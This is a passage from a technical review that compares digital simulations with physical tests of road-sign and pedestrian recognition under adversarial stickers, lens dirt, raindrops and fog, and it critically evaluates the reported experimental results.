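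The choice of test can change whether a defence looks worthwhile. Hingun and colleagues retrained the detectors on pictures with optimised stickers. For YOLOF and small stickers, the attack's success rate fell only from 88.6 to 73.4 percent in the simple test, but from 38.9 to 12.7 percent in REAP. For DINO it fell to 0.1 percent in REAP, although the retrained detector found signs better with stickers than without. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to the training stickers.

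REAP is still a digital approximation. It used 44 pairs of real and rendered stickers to measure errors in colour and position, but did not test whether a detector failed on both pictures of a pair. REAP is good evidence that crude pasting exaggerates the danger of small patterned stickers. It is still unknown whether a small sticker would fool Faster R-CNN on 39 percent of real signs.

### Ninety photographs of stickered signs

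Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, built a larger set of real signs with stickers. They bought six US road signs and used the black and white sticker method from the 2017 stop sign experiment to target 15 other sign labels in turn on each one. They photographed the 90 results from the front and cropped the photos closely. The small US classifier from that experiment misclassified all 90, 86 of them with the intended label.

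Stickers can therefore keep their effect when applied by hand and photographed, at least in favourable conditions. The test of stickered signs didn't cover distance, motion or steep angles, and it used the same classifier that had already proved easy to fool.

Zhao and Stamm warn that physical stickers and digital simulations give very different results because of curved surfaces, focus blur, sensor noise and the sampling of the image into pixels. However, their warning concerns defences against stickers, and they don't report results for the same defences on simulated pictures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

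One of their results suggests how such a difference could arise. They tried a defence that uses the digital plan of where each sticker should be to fill in those areas from the surrounding picture. It restored the correct label in 68 percent of the photographs. Zhao and Stamm attribute the failures mainly to real stickers being slightly out of place. In a simulated picture, each sticker would be exactly where the plan specified, so a digital test would probably make this defence look better than it is.

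Misplacement harms some defences more than others. Another defence used the same approach but turned dark pixels white and light pixels black in the marked areas, and it restored the correct label in 92 percent of the photographs. It only had to disrupt the stickers, while the earlier defence had to reconstruct the sign behind them.

### Ordinary stickers in chosen positions

Bayzidi and colleagues made the closest comparison between digital and real stickers. They worked with ordinary-looking stickers and chose only which ones to use and where to put them. They trained 11 classifiers on about 50,000 pictures of German signs in 43 classes and tested stickers on five signs: 30 km/h, yield, stop, no entry and children crossing. Before pasting a sticker into a picture, their software matched the sticker to the picture's brightness, contrast and blur.

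In the digital tests, stickers reduced accuracy only slightly when placed at random, but a lot when their positions were chosen to confuse a classifier. They affected recognition of the 30 km/h sign the most and the stop sign the least. Two or three stickers in the middle of the children crossing sign were enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

Sticker positions that fooled one classifier also tended to fool others, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which classifier a car uses. When Bayzidi and colleagues chose positions using the network ResNet18, average accuracy across all 11 classifiers fell to 30 percent. By contrast, the most effective universal patch, a printed pattern designed to fool a classifier wherever it is placed, left average accuracy at 91 percent.

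The team then put stickers on real signs. They fixed a phone with a 4K camera to a car's dashboard and filmed while driving towards each sign from 50 metres away. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they picked two classifiers for each sign, except the children crossing sign, for which they picked three. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Sign | No stickers | Ordinary stickers, chosen positions | Stickers with a computed pattern | Universal printed patch |
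|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85 | 0.71 | 29.22 | 100.00 |
| Yield | 100.00 | 2.59 | 67.12 | 99.37 |
| Stop | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| No entry | 99.64 | 5.15 | 71.95 | 100.00 |
| Children crossing | 100.00 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 99.37 |

The ordinary stickers degraded performance the most even though they covered the least of the sign, 18 percent on average. The universal patch covered 24 percent and had almost no effect. The patterned stickers, made with the 2017 method, covered 20 percent and had mixed results.

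None of the stickers had any effect on the stop sign, whereas in the 2017 drive-by test, stickers made with the same method made a classifier mislabel the sign in most frames. The later classifiers were much deeper and used far more detailed images, at 299 × 299 pixels instead of 32 × 32. Either change could explain the different results, but nobody has tested them separately.

The stop sign held up best of the five in both the digital and road tests. The two rankings can't be compared much beyond that, because the other four signs' scores all fell to about 5 percent or less on the road. Small differences between scores that low could easily come from the particular classifiers or drive.

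The average accuracy also agrees, perhaps by luck. In the digital tests, classifiers facing stickers positioned to fool them averaged about 22 percent accuracy over the five signs, and the five road results average 22 percent as well. But on the road, one sign stayed at 100 percent and the other four fell almost to zero, so none scored near 22 percent. The road tests also used only a few of the 11 classifiers. The matching average is therefore weak evidence that a digital test would predict the score for any one sign.

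Bayzidi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the location of each sign's distinguishing features. A 30 km/h sign differs from a 20 or 80 km/h sign only in its first digit. A stop sign has a word across its face and an octagonal outline that no other sign in the set shares, so a small sticker cannot hide everything that identifies it.

Not all of these failures show that a classifier is poor at recognising signs. Once a sticker completely covers the 3, a person couldn't read the speed limit either, and the most a classifier could do is give a low-confidence answer. Failures on the yield sign are more worrying, because drivers can recognise its upside-down triangle even when part of it is hidden. A classifier that fails on it is probably not using the outline well.

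### Why covering a feature survives the road

A sticker that covers a digit on a sign hides it at every distance, because the sticker and the digit shrink together in the image as the car moves away. Blur, noise and compression can't restore the digit.

A fine pattern works only if it reaches the classifier more or less intact. With the 6 mm lens and 3-micrometre pixels used in the earlier examples, a detail 1 cm wide fills one pixel from 20 metres away and less than half a pixel from 50 metres. At 50 metres, neighbouring details merge into an average colour, but a plain sticker 15 cm wide still covers 6 pixels and hides whatever is behind it. Inaccurate printer colours or a change in the light can also spoil a pattern, whereas the exact shade of a sticker over a digit hardly matters.

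The experiments support this explanation, though none of them isolates the cause. Eykholt and colleagues found that finely pixelated patterns lost their effect sooner as the distance grew. Bayzidi and colleagues inspected the patterned stickers from their road tests and concluded that they had worked mainly by covering important parts of the sign, with the pattern contributing little. Confirming this would require putting plain stickers of the same shape in the same places and checking whether accuracy fell as far. The universal patch, which failed, comes close to the opposite test because it had a strong pattern but left the important features visible.

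Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) make a similar argument in *Adversarial Sticker*, based mostly on tests with faces. They used shop-bought stickers and chose only the position and angle, which printing errors can't distort. In digital tests on two sets of 1,000 faces, they tried every allowed position. For at least 96 percent of the faces that a sticker could disguise, the successful positions formed clusters instead of isolated points, so a sticker slightly out of place should still work.

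In the best result on real faces, stickers caused a wrong identification in 98 percent of video frames as the person turned their head. The stickers couldn't cover the eyes or mouth, so an ordinary sticker can succeed without hiding the most obvious features. Faces in such tests are close to the camera, so the result is not evidence about signs 50 metres away.

If the explanation is right, digital approximations should be better at predicting the effect of a sticker that covers a feature than of one with a fine pattern. To simulate covering a feature, the software mainly has to put the sticker in the right place at the right size. For a pattern, it also has to reproduce the printed colours, the light, the blur and the camera's resolution. The REAP results show that an error in the light alone can shift the success rate by 23 points.

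Bayzidi and colleagues did not test other materials, such as fluorescent stickers, which a camera may record quite differently from ordinary ones. The 11 classifiers they tested were all designed between 2014 and 2017. A newer model might make better use of a yield sign's outline, but it could not recover a digit that a sticker completely hides.

### Stickers that nobody aimed at a model

Most people who put stickers on road signs are not trying to confuse a classifier. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that such stickers are mostly harmless, because up to five random stickers, covering up to about 20 percent of a sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy. This is probably the most useful result for everyday driving, but it comes only from digital tests, since the road tests included only stickers in chosen positions.

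The result is also an average over 100 random arrangements, which can hide a few bad ones. If one arrangement in 50 covered the decisive digit and made the classifier fail, while the others had no effect, average accuracy would fall by only 2 points. Harmful arrangements do exist among random ones, since the researchers found their most harmful positions by searching random arrangements.

Real vandals don't choose positions at random either. They may prefer the middle of a sign, where a sticker is most visible and where a speed limit sign has its digits. They may also put stickers only as high as they can reach. A digital test could imitate these habits if someone first recorded where stickers appear on real signs.

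*ShapeShifter* (2018) presents examples from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, of signs that a person would recognise but a detector mislabelled. They include stop signs with graffiti or stickers, signs partly covered by the elements and signs in other languages. Accidental damage can therefore cause errors even on stop signs, the sturdiest signs in the German tests. These examples were picked because they were unusual, though, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. Measuring that would require photographs of signs on the road, collected without regard to whether a model classifies them correctly.

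Natural coverings may also be harder to imitate than stickers. Snow has thickness and casts shadows. A branch has gaps between its leaves, and depending on where they fall, a flat patch of the same area could hide more or fewer of a sign's important features than the branch does.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether computed patterns deserve so much attention. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes less skill than computing a pattern. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that need a stop sign have never had one. A car has to handle a missing sign safely whatever the cause. A classifier that resists rare patterns but reads ordinary signs less well may not be an improvement.

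This argument is persuasive when the car misses a sign entirely, because it may still be able to use a map or the layout of the junction to determine that it should stop. The argument is less persuasive when the car mistakes one sign for another, since a false speed limit gives no indication that anything is missing. For a developer with limited time, plain coverings over the features that distinguish one sign from another are therefore a better first test than computed patterns. They take no special skill to make, they can occur by accident, and the road tests suggest that their effects carry over from edited pictures to real signs.

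## Experiments with dirty, wet and covered lenses

A drop or smear on the lens affects every object that appears behind it, not just one object as a sticker on a sign does. A fair test of a digital version of this effect needs three pictures of each scene: one through clean glass, one through dirty glass, and the clean picture with digital dirt added. The first two are hard to get from a moving car because the scene changes in the time it takes to dirty the glass.

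### Two cameras, one of them wet

In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) mounted two cameras 29 mm apart behind a clear chamber with two compartments. A nozzle sprayed water into one compartment, which left streaks and drops 1 to 8 mm wide in front of one lens, while the other compartment stayed dry. The team collected about 50,000 pairs of wet and dry pictures while driving around Oxford and labelled the road markings in 500 of them.

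Porav and colleagues also added digital drops to the dry pictures. The software treats each drop as a small lens and fills it with pixels from elsewhere in the picture, taking them from farther away where the water is thicker. Neighbouring drops merge, and drops wider than 4 mm can slide. The shapes come from earlier studies of real drops, but they don't describe fitting the drops' size, number or blur to their own wet pictures.

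The table shows how well a network found road markings. The score is the intersection over union for the markings, in percent.

| Test | Real drops | Digital drops |
|---|---|---|
| No drops | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Drops | 39.6 | 28.7 |
| Drops, network retrained with rainy pictures | 43.4 | 54.1 |
| Drops removed by a restoration network | 54.4 | 56.9 |

The network lost 31 points with digital drops and only 20 with real ones, so the digital test overestimated the damage by about half. The difference may be due to the aperture. The digital model uses a pinhole camera, in which even a small drop replaces all the light at the pixels it covers. The real lenses had apertures that opened to 3.2 mm, wide enough for a 1 mm drop to have only the faint effect described earlier. The digital drops may also have been larger or more numerous than the real ones.

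Comparing pixels would have suggested the opposite, that real drops do more damage than digital ones. The typical pixel error relative to the dry picture was roughly 22 percent of the full range for real drops and 14 percent for digital ones. Strengthening the digital drops until the pixel errors matched would presumably have lowered the network's score on them, moving it even further from the score on real drops. Part of the difference in pixel error probably comes from the two cameras' slightly different views. If the labels follow the dry view, this mismatch also lowers the score for real drops, and the digital test overstated the damage by more than the table suggests.

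The digital test was even less accurate about the benefit of retraining, which raised the score by 25 points on digital drops but only 4 on real ones. The same program draws all the digital drops, so a network can learn their style. Restoration beat retraining in both tests, by 3 points with digital drops and 11 with real ones. The restoration network processed only about one full-sized picture per second, so a developer who saw just the digital results might reasonably have decided that 3 points weren't worth the delay.

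Porav and colleagues also added digital drops to Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes, which lowered a segmentation model's mIoU from 69.2 to 40.5 percent. There is no matching result with real drops.

### Sprayed drops in front of a screen

In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) sprayed water on a sheet of glass and held it between a camera and a computer screen. The screen showed one clean picture at a time while they moved and rotated the glass for five seconds. They counted the attack as successful if a classifier mislabelled even one frame.

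For the digital version, the researchers trained a network to generate drops, using 1,119 pairs of photographs that showed the same scene with and without real drops. They trained it to make drops that looked real and caused errors. For each test picture, the software searched for an arrangement of drops that would cause an error. The table gives the success rates in percent, before and after the researchers retrained the classifiers on digital drops.

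| Pictures | Digital, before | Physical, before | Digital, after | Physical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.5 | 92.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| Chinese road signs | 72.6 | 54.0 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| German road signs | 66.6 | 59.0 | 23.5 | 37.0 |

The digital test ranked the three classifiers in the reverse order of the physical test before retraining, and in the same order after it. With only three classifiers, each tested on different pictures, neither result is strong evidence about whether the two tests rank classifiers alike.

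The levels aren't comparable either, because the physical test tries many drop arrangements on each picture, and any of them can cause an error. If only 2 percent of arrangements fooled a classifier and five seconds of video contained 40 independent arrangements, at least one would succeed for 55 percent of pictures, which is close to the physical results for road signs. The success rate can therefore be high even when the classifier gets almost every frame right. Liu and colleagues also give no error rate for dry glass, so some of the errors may have come from filming a screen rather than from the drops.

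The generated drops resembled real ones. On a common statistical measure of the distance between two sets of images, generated and real drops were 34.0 apart, close to the 33.3 between two halves of the real set. The success rates with generated and real drops still differed, possibly because the numbers of attempts were different.

Training on digital drops helped against real water, cutting the physical success rates by 22 to 27 points, compared with 36 to 54 points for the digital ones. As in the Oxford experiment, the digital test correctly showed an improvement but overestimated its size.

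Sprayed water only approximates rain. *LLPR* (2026), a paper on removing drops from pictures, points out that an earlier collection used flat glass 2 to 5 cm from the camera, while windscreens are curved and their distance from the camera varies. It also reports subtle differences between sprayed and natural drops, so its test pictures show real rain on windscreens and windows. *Unsupervised Network for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (2024) excludes the synthetic half of a public raindrop collection because the drops and the background in real pictures are not equally in focus. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) includes real pictures focused on the drops and others focused on the background, with the glass 5 to 25 cm from the camera.

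Papers sometimes call entirely digital drops "natural". *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) imitates drops by blurring patches of a picture and adding a fish-eye distortion. It reports that "natural rain" lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3 percent, compared with 60 percent for drops in chosen positions. The "natural rain" consisted of the same digital drops placed at random, so the comparison shows that position matters a great deal but not how much real rain would matter. The paper proposes printing the drops on a translucent sticker for the lens, although ordinary ink dims or tints light and does not bend it as water does.

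### Printed dots as artificial dirt

A printed dot is easier to reproduce than a drop of water, and researchers can make the same one twice. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film and stuck the film to a camera lens. Through the camera, each dot looked like a faint, blurry spot. They modelled it as

I′ = (1 − α)·I + α·γ, with α = α_max·exp(−(ρ²/r²)^β)

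Here, I is the clean picture, γ is the dot's colour, ρ is the distance from the dot's centre and r sets its size. The opacity α is highest at the centre, at α_max, and β controls how sharply it falls off. With α_max = 0.3, r = 40 pixels and β = 1, the dot replaces 30 percent of the light at its centre, 11 percent at a distance of 40 pixels and about half a percent at 80 pixels.

This study gives the clearest account of fitting a digital model to a real lens. The researchers kept the camera fixed and photographed a scene with and without a printed dot. They added a digital dot to the clean photograph and adjusted it until the result matched the photograph with the printed dot as closely as possible, using a score that compares the structure of two pictures. They repeated this with 50 dots to find one shared size, opacity and softness, and worked out how the camera recorded each printed colour.

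Below a certain size, smaller printed dots made the spot in the picture fainter but no smaller, as the optical model of dust on a lens predicts. The digital model is incomplete because it adds the same amount of coloured light to a dim scene as to a bright one, whereas a real dot would look darker in the dim scene.

The researchers chose the positions and colours of six dots to make the classifier ResNet-50 give a particular wrong label. The table shows the results in percent.

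| Object and test | Correct | Intended wrong label | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, clean pictures | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Keyboard, digital dots | 48 | 36 | 16 |
| Keyboard, real sticker | 27 | 55 | 18 |
| Street sign, clean pictures | 64 | 0 | 36 |
| Street sign, digital dots | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Street sign, real sticker | 19 | 61 | 20 |

The real stickers appear more harmful than the digital ones, the reverse of the Oxford result with water. But the digital tests used a public collection of photographs, while each physical test used 1,000 video frames of a single object. Li and colleagues don't report how often the classifier recognised those objects without the sticker. The real dots may have been stronger than the digital ones, or these objects may have been easy to misclassify. Filming the same objects through a clean lens and adding digital dots to those frames would have separated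 the two explanations.

The study also shows why fitting the model matters. When the software could choose any colour, size and opacity, digital dots made the classifier label 83 percent of street signs "projector". The printable dots produced their intended label, "guitar pick", for only 34 percent. Some of the difference may arise because some labels are easier to induce than others, but the unrestricted dots were also far more opaque and used colours that the researchers could not print. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) similarly allows any colour in its digital tests but uses only pink, blue and green patches in its physical tests.

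### A patch that hides stop signs

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues extended the idea to object detectors in *The Translucent Patch* (2020). They printed soft coloured ovals on transparent paper, in a pattern computed to hide stop signs from the YOLOv5 detector while still letting it detect other objects. For the physical test, they put the patch on a webcam and filmed driving videos on a computer screen. Their digital model resembles the one for dots, but they chose its opacity and softness by hand and don't describe fitting them to photographs.

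In the digital test, the patch lowered the average precision for stop signs from 95.2 to 52.7 percent, a loss of 42.5 points. In the physical test, the detector missed 42.3 percent of the signs. These figures measure different things, although Zolfi and colleagues present them as counterparts. The physical figure is the share of signs missed at one confidence threshold, whereas average precision covers a range of thresholds and also reflects false detections. The closeness of the two numbers is therefore not evidence that the patch had an equally large effect in both tests.

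The digital result also depends heavily on the opacity setting. Average precision was 70 percent at a maximum opacity of 0.3 and 52 percent at 0.5. A small error in this hand-chosen setting could shift the result by several points in either direction.

The result most relevant to ordinary dirt comes from a patch with random positions and colours. It made the detector miss 20.6 percent of stop signs in the physical test, about half as many as the optimised patch. Soft blobs can therefore impair detection considerably even when they haven't been optimised against a model. Zolfi and colleagues also noticed that in most scenes with the optimised patch, the detector eventually found the stop sign, but so late that little time was left to brake. An average over frames doesn't measure this delay.

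They also put plain coloured films over a camera on a Tesla Model X. A red film hid a stop sign, and a cyan film made the car's display show a red traffic light as green. These demonstrations have no digital counterpart.

### Mud on parking cameras

Mud is more common than printed dots, but its effect is harder to measure. Parking cameras sit outside the car, where tyres throw mud and water at them. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of pictures from such cameras, includes what it describes as the first public data for detecting dirt on the lens. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers mostly at the car-parts supplier Valeo, describes how the team dirtied lenses and then drove around. The researchers point out that these pictures can't show how much the dirt lowers a model's score, because no clean version of the same scene exists.

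The researchers therefore generated dirt with CycleGAN, a method that learns to turn one type of picture into another without matched pairs. CycleGAN alters the whole picture, so a second network outlines the dirt, and the software blurs the outline and pastes only the dirty area onto the clean original. The blur imitates the soft edges of real dirt, though the researchers don't derive its width from the camera's aperture. They warn that this method doesn't suit water. A second method, DirtyGAN, creates new dirt shapes by blending the outlines of existing dirt.

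The generated dirt lowered a segmentation model's mIoU from 56.6 to 34.8 percent on WoodScape pictures, and from 38.1 to 26.6 percent on Cityscapes. Both results come from digital tests only. Some of the loss is unavoidable if the score includes pixels behind opaque mud, since the camera can't record the scene there. Separate scores for pixels behind the dirt and pixels around it would show whether the dirt also makes the model mislabel areas that are still visible.

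Other results from the same study show that generated dirt is useful for supplementing real training pictures but does not replace them well. Participants without expertise could not tell generated dirt from real dirt, but the differences affected training. A network trained to outline dirt using 8,000 generated pictures scored only 47 percent on real dirt, compared with 74 percent for one trained on 8,000 real pictures. Combining both sets raised the score to 92 percent, while ordinary edits to the real pictures, such as flipping them, raised it only to 78 percent.

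### Three ways to imitate a dirty lens

Most digital versions of a dirty lens use one of three methods.

| Method | What it requires | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp opaque patches | A size, position and colour | Specks that should only dim the scene hide it completely |
| Soft masks from the optical formula | The dirt's size and position, the focal length and the aperture, or photographs to fit | Uneven texture, and the way water bends light |
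| Textures copied or generated from real dirt | Many pictures of dirty lenses, with the dirt outlined | Blur and lighting belong to the original camera and scene |

Sharp patches are reasonable only for thick deposits much wider than the aperture, and even those have soft edges. The opaque mud in the benchmark spatter operation has edges that are too sharp. Soft masks suit dust, small specks and printed dots, but a soft shape alone doesn't make the severity realistic. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a tool for testing how robots track their own position, draws dirt as dark, out-of-focus spots and raises the number of spots from 15 to 150. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) gives each dust grain a soft edge and puts 30 to 100 grains in a picture. It uses that range because it darkens the picture noticeably, which doesn't show how dirty a real lens would have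 to be to have the same effect.

Copied textures can reproduce the irregular shapes of mud, but they also keep some of the original lighting. Mud photographed under a bright sky includes light scattered from that sky, so it will look too bright in a picture of a tunnel. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), which adds WoodScape dirt patterns and simulated dirt to driving pictures, partly addresses this by making the simulated dirt stronger over bright areas.

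For dust and other small specks, a fitted soft mask is probably the best starting point, because a developer can calibrate it with a few pairs of photographs from the target camera. Large splashes of mud need real textures, and water needs its own optical model. These recommendations rest mainly on optics, since none of the studies tests all three methods against the same dirty lens.

None of the experiments measures case agreement either. Researchers could test it with the Oxford pictures by adding simulated drops to each dry picture, matching the position and size of the real drops in its wet counterpart. They could then check whether the network misses the same road markings in the real and simulated wet pictures.

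### Detecting dirt is a different task

Much of the research on dirty lenses is about detecting the dirt. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the picture into tiles and estimates how much of each tile the dirt covers, so that the car can clean the lens when needed. A good score shows that the estimated coverage is accurate, but not whether the car can still recognize signs.

The danger from dirt on a lens depends on what it hides as well as how much it covers. A small splash that hides a distant pedestrian can be more dangerous than mud over a large area of sky. The effect also depends on the task. Uřičář and colleagues show an example in which a model still detects a bus behind a large water drop but labels the road there badly. To estimate risk from coverage, a developer needs to measure recognition with and without the same dirt.

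*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) has the same limitation. Its system raises an alarm when something covers a camera. On 100 synthetic sequences made from public videos, it gave no false alarms but missed half of the events. These figures don't measure how well a recognition model would have performed during the missed events. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) similarly criticises earlier work on dirty cameras for neglecting the wider effects on perception.

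Even the detection scores need careful interpretation. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that the WoodScape data has imprecise outlines of dirt and leakage, meaning that the training set contains information from the test pictures. Leakage can make a network look better at detecting unfamiliar dirt than it is.

### Dust and dew

The physical evidence on dust and condensation consists of pictures without recognition scores. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) describes dust on the protective glass in front of a camera's sensor. The resulting spots spread and fade as the aperture widens, which supports using soft masks but doesn't show how the spots affect a model.

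*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports an accidental case of dew on a lens. The team mounted a camera outside a car to photograph foggy streets in Zurich, but fog droplets condensed on the lens soon after the car started moving. The droplets severely blurred the pictures and reduced their contrast, so the team moved the camera behind the windscreen. They did not measure how the dew affected recognition. This matters when comparing digital fog with real fog, because pictures from a camera outside the car may also show the effects of a wet lens.

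## Experiments in real and artificial fog and smoke

To check rendered fog (fog that software adds to a clear picture), researchers need a clear and a foggy picture of the same scene, the distance to each object, and the visibility at the time of the foggy picture. No source of fog lets them get all of this under realistic conditions.

| Source of fog | What it offers | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
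| Fog chamber | Measured visibility, and one scene with and without fog | Long distances, outdoor light |
| Haze machine outdoors | Clear and hazy pictures of one real scene | Measured visibility, moving traffic |
| Natural fog | Real droplets, daylight, distances and traffic | A matching clear picture, measured visibility |

### Making fog and waiting for it

Cerema, a French public agency, runs a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and about 2 metres high. Operators control both the visibility and the droplet size. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), one instrument measures visibilities from 5 to 1,000 metres every second, and another measures droplets of 0.4 to 40 micrometres every minute. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) reports that the chamber uses small droplets to imitate radiation fog, which forms as the ground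 cools overnight, and large ones to imitate advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface.

Fog is hard to keep steady, even in a chamber. For *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (2025), Fadl, Schön and colleagues filled the CARISSMA test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, with fog until visibility fell to about 8 metres, then recorded for around ten minutes while visibility rose to 100 metres. Contact with the cold floor and walls made layers of fog move, so the visibility readings fluctuated. They recommend using pictures from at least 30 consecutive seconds for each reading.

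Moving objects make it harder to match clear and foggy pictures. *A New Real-World Video Dataset for the Comparison of Defogging Algorithms* (2023) solves this problem with stop-motion. The researchers placed a small remote-controlled car in a chamber, filmed it in clear air, added fog and filmed again as the fog dispersed. They repeated this at each position of the car and sorted the frames into videos with steady visibility. A depth camera recorded the distances, so the videos could also be used to test rendered fog.

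The photograph collections O-HAZE and Dense-HAZE pair clear pictures of outdoor scenes with pictures of the same scenes in haze made by machines. Researchers made the collections to judge haze-removal software by comparing the pixels of its output with those of the clear picture. Testing a road sign detector would also require road scenes with labelled signs.

Natural fog is the condition developers care about, but nobody can repeat it. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) collected driving data from cameras, lidar, radar and infrared sensors in clear weather, snow, and light and dense fog. In hard scenes, their method of combining the sensors improved average precision by more than 8 percent over earlier methods. The result shows the value of extra sensors but does not isolate the effect of fog, because the foggy and clear pictures show different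 roads and traffic. Some road users are also scarce, with cyclists appearing only 47 times in the dense-fog part.

Real fog datasets usually have no visibility readings, so *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses rendered fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres to find where detection starts to fail.

### One detector in chamber fog and rendered fog

Cerema's researchers made the most direct comparison, in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023). They filmed 100 pedestrians walking the same route through a mock street in the chamber, in clear air and in fog with target visibilities of 23 and 10 metres. Some pedestrians carried objects that changed their outline, such as a backpack, an open umbrella or a snowboard. The farthest point of the route was about 18 metres from the camera.

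The detector was YOLOv3, a model from 2018. Its score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. A detection counted only if its box and the true box had an intersection over union of at least 0.7. The table shows how the score changed with visibility in daytime. The four rows from 19 to 26 metres come from the recordings with a target visibility of 23 metres, which together scored 0.56.

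| Visibility in the chamber | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.65 |
| 24–26 m | 0.64 |
| 23 m | 0.59 |
| 22 m | 0.54 |
| 19–21 m | 0.50 |
| 10 m | 0.08 |

If the table is right, fog with 25-metre visibility barely lowers the detector's score, but fog with 20-metre visibility lowers it by nearly a quarter. The real decline is probably more gradual. Visibility drifted during the recordings, so the rows may also differ in which pedestrians were in view and how far away they were.

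The collapse at 10 metres' visibility is easier to explain. At that visibility, an object 18 metres away keeps less than half a percent of its contrast. Pedestrians in the back half of the scene disappeared from the ordinary camera's pictures, so the researchers had to label them with a thermal camera.

They then added fog to the clear pictures with Koschmieder's formula, taking distances from the stereo camera. With visibility set to 23 metres, the scores were 6 to 12 percent lower than in the chamber, depending on what the pedestrians carried. With the visibility measured at each moment, they were 8 to 13 percent lower. The more accurate values made the agreement slightly worse because they averaged 21.8 metres, which made the fog a little denser when the rendering was already too harsh.

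For judging the fog itself, the drop in the detector's score from clear air is a better measure than the score. For pedestrians without bulky objects, the detector scored 0.74 in clear air, 0.64 in chamber fog and about 0.60 in rendered fog. The score fell by 0.10 in chamber fog and about 0.14 in rendered fog, so the rendering overstated the drop by around 40 percent. The researchers, who compare the scores themselves, present a disparity of around 10 percent as a good match.

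In both real and rendered fog, the detector did best on pedestrians without bulky objects, slightly worse on those with small objects and much worse on those with large ones. The order was the same in clear air, though, so reproducing it was not a demanding test of the rendering. The researchers tested only one detector, so the results don't establish whether models would rank the same in rendered fog as in real fog. They also compared total scores, not individual failures, so it is unknown whether the detector failed on the same cases in both.

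Their data would allow a closer check, because each pedestrian walked the same route in clear air and in fog. Researchers could divide the route into short stretches and compare where the detector lost each person in the two conditions. Poses would still differ slightly between walks, but repeating the walk in clear air would show how many failures change because of pose alone.

### Why the rendered fog was too strong

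The Cerema team suspects that their estimate of the airlight, the ambient light that fog scatters into the camera, contributes to the error. They set it to the average brightness of the brightest tenth of each picture, which can be too high if the scene contains a bright wall or window. Too much airlight doesn't change the difference in brightness between a pedestrian and the background at the same distance, but it makes that difference a smaller fraction of the total brightness. Measuring the airlight in some of the chamber's foggy pictures and testing the rendering on others would show how much of the error this explains.

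Light that scatters more than once is another possible cause. Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023) simulated this light in *SWEET* by tracing millions of random paths through computer-generated street scenes. Each path changed direction whenever it hit a droplet. They compared the result with Koschmieder's formula and with two photographs of a French motorway, one in clear air and one in fog with 156-metre visibility.

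Real fog and traced fog both softened the edges of objects, while the formula left them sharp. The formula also made the daytime pictures too bright. At night it left out the glow around lamps and nearly erased a street lamp that stayed bright in the traced version.

The formula hid too much in one simulated scene and too little in another. On a country road, a car, trees and a viaduct were visible in the traced fog but not with the formula. On a town street with 20-metre visibility, two pedestrians were partly visible with the formula but not in the traced fog. This fits Lee and Shang's argument that scattered light destroys small details but preserves more of the contrast of large shapes. The pedestrians in the Cerema chamber were close and therefore large in the picture, so the formula may exaggerate the effect of fog on them and understate it for distant pedestrians.

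The traced scenes had no surface textures, and the motorway photographs showed a different place in much thinner fog. The comparison is therefore good evidence that real fog blurs edges, but weak evidence of how much contrast remains. Ben-Daoued and colleagues also did not run a detector.

*SynFog* (2024) describes a closer match between a real and a simulated scene. The researchers photographed a colour chart in a small chamber, then rebuilt the chamber in the graphics program Blender with the same lighting, chart and camera properties. As the fog thickened, the values in each colour channel followed the same trend in the Blender simulation as in the real pictures, but not when the fog was simulated with the standard formula. A colour chart can be used to check the brightness and colour of simulated fog, but not whether a detector would still find a pedestrian in it.

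### Artificial fog is an approximation too

A short fog chamber can reproduce the low contrast of a distant object but not its small size. A pedestrian 18 metres away in fog with 23-metre visibility keeps about 10 percent of their contrast, the same as one 117 metres away in fog with 150-metre visibility. With the 6 mm lens and 3-micrometre pixels used in earlier examples, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high at 18 metres but only 29 at 117, so a detector that works in the chamber could easily miss distant pedestrians on the road.

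Thinner fog doesn't solve the problem, because when visibility is 150 metres, an object at the far end of a 30-metre chamber still keeps 55 percent of its contrast. Longer chambers help, and at least one is 200 metres long. But most published chamber scores come from dense fog and short distances, so they are most relevant to slow driving and emergency braking.

Distance mattered a lot in the Ingolstadt tests. Fadl and colleagues placed a pedestrian dummy in fog, 10 to 50 metres from the cameras, and ran two pretrained detectors, YOLO11x and DETR. The table shows the detectors' confidence scores for a person in three of these tests.

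| Visibility | Distance | Contrast left | YOLO11x | DETR |
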